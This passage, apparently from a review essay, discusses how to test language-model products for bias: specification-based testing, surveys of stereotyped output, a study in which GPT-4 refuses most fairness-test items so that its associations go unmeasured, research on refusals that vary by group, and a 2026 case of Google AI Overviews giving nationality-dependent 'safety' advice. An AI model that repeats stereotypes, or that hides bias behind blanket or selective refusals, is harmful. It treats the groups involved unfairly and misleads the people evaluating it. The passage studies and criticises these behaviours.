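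Wang and colleagues make the more contentious claim that product specifications should have priority over "abstract social biases or ethical principles". They argue that people disagree about what is harmful, that products can reasonably follow different rules, and that safety research has too little money to spend on vague goals. With a clear specification, testers know what counts as a failure and developers know what to repair.

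Other researchers treat bias as a safety problem in its own right. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a broad survey, argues that widely used models can deepen social divisions by repeating stereotypes, and that biased output in healthcare, education or law can lead to unfair decisions. Such stereotypes persist in current chatbots. In *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, Jeffay (2026) describes research in Israel which found that popular chatbots tend to associate Jewish people with privilege and dominance, and less with warmth.

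Safety training can also hide a bias without removing it. *Silenced Biases* (2025) notes that GPT-4 declined to answer 98 per cent of the time on one well-known kind of fairness test, which looks fair but leaves its associations unmeasured. Refusals may themselves be unfair, and *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how they vary with the group a request is about. If a chatbot refuses to write cruel jokes about one group but writes them about another, an overall refusal rate will hide the difference.

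A failure at Google in August 2026 shows why bias is hard to separate from product safety. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, tested a Reddit user's finding about AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above Google's search results. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", AI Overviews advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about people from India and other countries. The answers contain no insults, and someone who read only one might take it for standard safety advice. The prejudice becomes obvious when a tester changes the nationality and compares the answers, as Perez and colleagues did with group names in 2022.

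That comparison fits the method that Wang and colleagues recommend. A specification could require that advice about being alone with someone not depend on that person's nationality, and a tester could check this in the finished product. Their objection applies most strongly to questionnaires about stereotypes that don't resemble anything a user would ask. It applies much less to testing for bias in general, because a developer can write a rule about bias as clear as one about threats or sexual content.

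People still disagree over who should write the rules. A company that wants its chatbot to offend people can write a specification that allows it, and the chatbot will pass testing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They advise testers to look for harms that the specification overlooks, such as when a vague policy on hate speech leads a product to refuse some hate and amplify the rest. They also concede that researchers studying risks to society may need a definition of harm that doesn't come from the company.

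The case for testing whole products is therefore much stronger than that for ranking bias lower. Developers will probably test for what is in their own specifications, so outside researchers can add more by looking for harms that no company has written down.
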